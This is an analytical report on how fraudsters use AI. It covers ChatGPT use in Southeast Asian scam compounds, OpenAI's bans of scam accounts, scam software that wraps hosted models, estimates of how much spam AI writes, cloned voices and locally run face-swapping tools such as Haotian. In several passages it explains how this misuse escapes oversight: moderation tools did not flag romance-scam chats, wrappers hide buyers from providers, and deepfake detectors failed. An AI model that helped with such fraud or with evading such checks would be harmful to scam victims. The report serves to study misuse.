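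OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users, probably in Cambodia, posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to scams. One website linked to the group imitated the FBI's complaint centre, so some victims who tried to report a scam may have reached another fraudster.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also collects fraud reports. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) cites the agency's figures, in which losses rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. Those totals cover fraud of every kind, so they don't show how much AI contributed to the rise.

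Police can give much higher estimates than victims do. INTERPOL surveyed 36 member states and concluded that more than half of cybercrime in Africa now involves AI in some way, according to The Record's *OpenAI*. The gap between this estimate and the FBI's 2.2% probably reflects who answered more than any difference between Africa and America. Neither figure separates hosted from local models.

### Text and translation in scam compounds

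The best evidence on how much fraudsters use hosted models is for text, because researchers have questioned the people who write scam messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of trafficking. The study covers "romance-baiting", in which a scammer builds a relationship by text over weeks or months and then steers the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform.

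From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the chat so far.

If those 34 were a random sample of scam workers, we could be 95% confident that at least 92% of all such workers used ChatGPT. But the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and people from the same compound would have had the same instructions. Workers who used ChatGPT every day may also have used a local model, and a worker who types messages may not know what the compound's software team runs. The interviews are good evidence that hosted use is very common among these workers, but they don't show what share of the messages came from hosted models.

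Managers had strictly forbidden workers to use Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. They chose an American hosted service, although the same fear could have led them to local models. Insiders also said that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than an API.

As a model provider, OpenAI saw a similar operation in the romance scam mentioned earlier, which it calls "Date Bait" and which was probably run from Cambodia. The scammers targeted Indonesian men using a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer's access, all of which OpenAI banned. Paid adverts for a fake dating agency led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies sent through the API. A "mentor" then pressed each man to pay for a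 series of tasks. Chinese-speaking supervisors also used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking workers.

Both routes used hosted models, but each one's share of the misuse would depend on whether you count accounts or messages. The API customer is one account, but its automated replies could have outnumbered all the messages the staff typed into ChatGPT.

OpenAI warned that its evidence of impact came mainly from the scammers' own messages, and the same caution applies to the scammers' daily reports. The reports gave each target a "kill" value, which was the amount the scammers hoped to extract at the end, not what the target had paid. This leaves the losses uncertain, but OpenAI received the requests, so the scammers clearly used hosted models.

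A hosted service can also process this kind of text without detecting misuse. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three moderation tools, including OpenAI's, and none flagged any of them. The messages mostly look like friendly conversation. The Record reports that OpenAI acted on a tip from WhatsApp in another case, which involved scam centres in Poipet, Cambodia. Misuse of hosted services may therefore be harder to spot in romance scams than in abusive images, which a classifier can judge individually.

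### Software sold to scammers

Scam compounds also buy software with AI built in. Di Girolamo, of the research group C4ADS, and the Associated Press examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. Both were advertised as products for Chinese businesses expanding abroad.

One tool, KT Smart Translation, connects a user's social media accounts to Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and South Korea's Papago for translation. It also has a role-play chatbot, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, that helps users pretend to work in a technical profession. These are all hosted services. Like most of the AI products that criminals sell to hackers, the software is a wrapper around other companies' models, so OpenAI might see only the software maker's account.

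A second tool, CloudSeven, lets managers monitor workers' screens. Its code can call more than 20 models and providers, including Claude, Gemini, and open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen. The open-weight models are probably hosted too, because the code reaches them through APIs and the providers include Fireworks, a hosting company. However, an API can also connect to a private server.

The code shows which models a program can call, but not which ones its users chose or how often. Di Girolamo could examine only the part of KT and CloudSeven that runs on the user's machine. Encryption hid much of a third program, SCRM Champion, which listed OpenAI's API but not the exact models.

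TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that scammers who bought such tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an Associated Press report in the Altoona Mirror (2026). The estimate measures the buyers' income, so it doesn't establish how much of the money depended on AI.

### How much spam does AI write?

The largest study of AI in malicious email was by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, which sells email security. The researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports the main finding.

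Barracuda's team had no way to find out who or what had written a particular email, so it assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 (*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). If a detector labelled one of those emails as AI-written, that counted as a false alarm, and the number of false alarms showed how far to trust the detector on later emails. The team tested three detectors this way, and also tested them on emails it had generated with various models.

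All three detectors found a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, the researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages.

The second figure shows that victims rarely notice when AI wrote a message. If 14% of the FBI's 24,768 complaints about business email compromise had involved an AI-written message, that would be about 3,500 complaints, but only 135 mentioned AI. The comparison is rough because the study counted emails that Barracuda stopped, while the FBI counted complaints, mostly about emails that reached the recipient.

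Barracuda benefits if customers worry about AI, but the method is reasonable and the academic ACM Internet Measurement Conference accepted the paper. The study's main weakness is that it assumes human spammers still write as they did in 2022. The 51% figure also covers spam, much of which is unwanted advertising rather than fraud. Attackers used models to produce several versions of the same message, so counting emails may overstate how many attackers use AI.

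None of this shows where the models ran. "We can only see the output, not how it was created," Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, says in CIO&Leader's *AI Now Writes Over Half of All Spam Emails, Finds New Study*. The detectors only separate AI-written text from human text, so spam written with ChatGPT and spam written with a small model on a laptop would both count towards the 51%. If that figure is exact, hosted models could have written between 0% and 51% of all spam.

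The detectors might also miss text from some models more often than from others. Suppose they recognise 90% of text from well-known hosted models but only 50% of text from altered local ones. If the two kinds produced equal amounts of spam, 64% of the emails they caught would come from hosted models.

### Cloned voices

The evidence on cloned voices is anecdotal. The FBI reports losses of more than $5 million from "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. Its figures don't connect the calls to any service or model. A frightened victim may also be unable to tell a cloned voice from a human impression.

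Fraudsters can clone a voice with a commercial service, which is easier to use, or with a downloaded model, which leaves no record with a voice company. They have reason to use both, but that doesn't show which is more common.

Investigators traced the voice in the Biden robocall to a hosted service, but that case is a poor guide to fraud. The robocall reached thousands of people, so analysts had recordings. Victims of distress scams usually get a single phone call and don't record it. Even if there is a recording, the phone line may have damaged any audio fingerprint. An audit of commercial services could show how easily a fraudster could clone someone's voice without permission, but not how many fraudsters do so.

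### Faces on live video calls

Face-swapping software replaces a caller's face with someone else's during a video call. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and at least three-quarters described the use of such software, typically in a short call to "prove" that an invented lover was real. The study doesn't name the software.

404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes how the news site bought Haotian AI, a program marketed to scammers, and watched a stranger with a gaming laptop take on a reporter's face during a Microsoft Teams call. *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), the Vietnamese anti-fraud group Chongluadao's translation of the investigation, adds that the program runs on the buyer's own computer and needs a powerful graphics card. A security researcher who inspected the program's files found inswapper, a face-swapping model that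 anyone can download.

This is good evidence of a locally run model, but the buyer still depends on a supplier. Haotian's staff installed the program remotely and made the custom face from photographs. So, like the operator of a nudify app, they knew who the customer was and whose face the customer wanted, and they had the same financial reason not to refuse. Unlike that operator, they would not normally see what the customer did with the face.

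Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, linked more than $4 million in payments to Haotian since October 2023. That would cover about 1,600 purchases at the price 404 Media paid, which was $2,496 for a year's use and one custom face. The number of scammers using it could be higher or lower, because a whole compound could share one copy and some buyers may have paid for several faces.

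The anti-fraud group told 404 Media that, besides Haotian, scam compounds use free open-source programs, tools they develop themselves and outside contractors. Detection software may not help to count them, since one detector that did well on other samples classified nearly all of Haotian's fakes as genuine.

A romance scammer can use both ChatGPT and a face-swapping program like Haotian. Suppose a scammer sends one victim 500 messages written with ChatGPT and makes two video calls with a face-swapping program that runs locally. The scam is 99.6% hosted if we count messages and calls, but both hosted and local if we count victims. The two calls may have mattered more than the 500 messages if the victim paid only after seeing a face.
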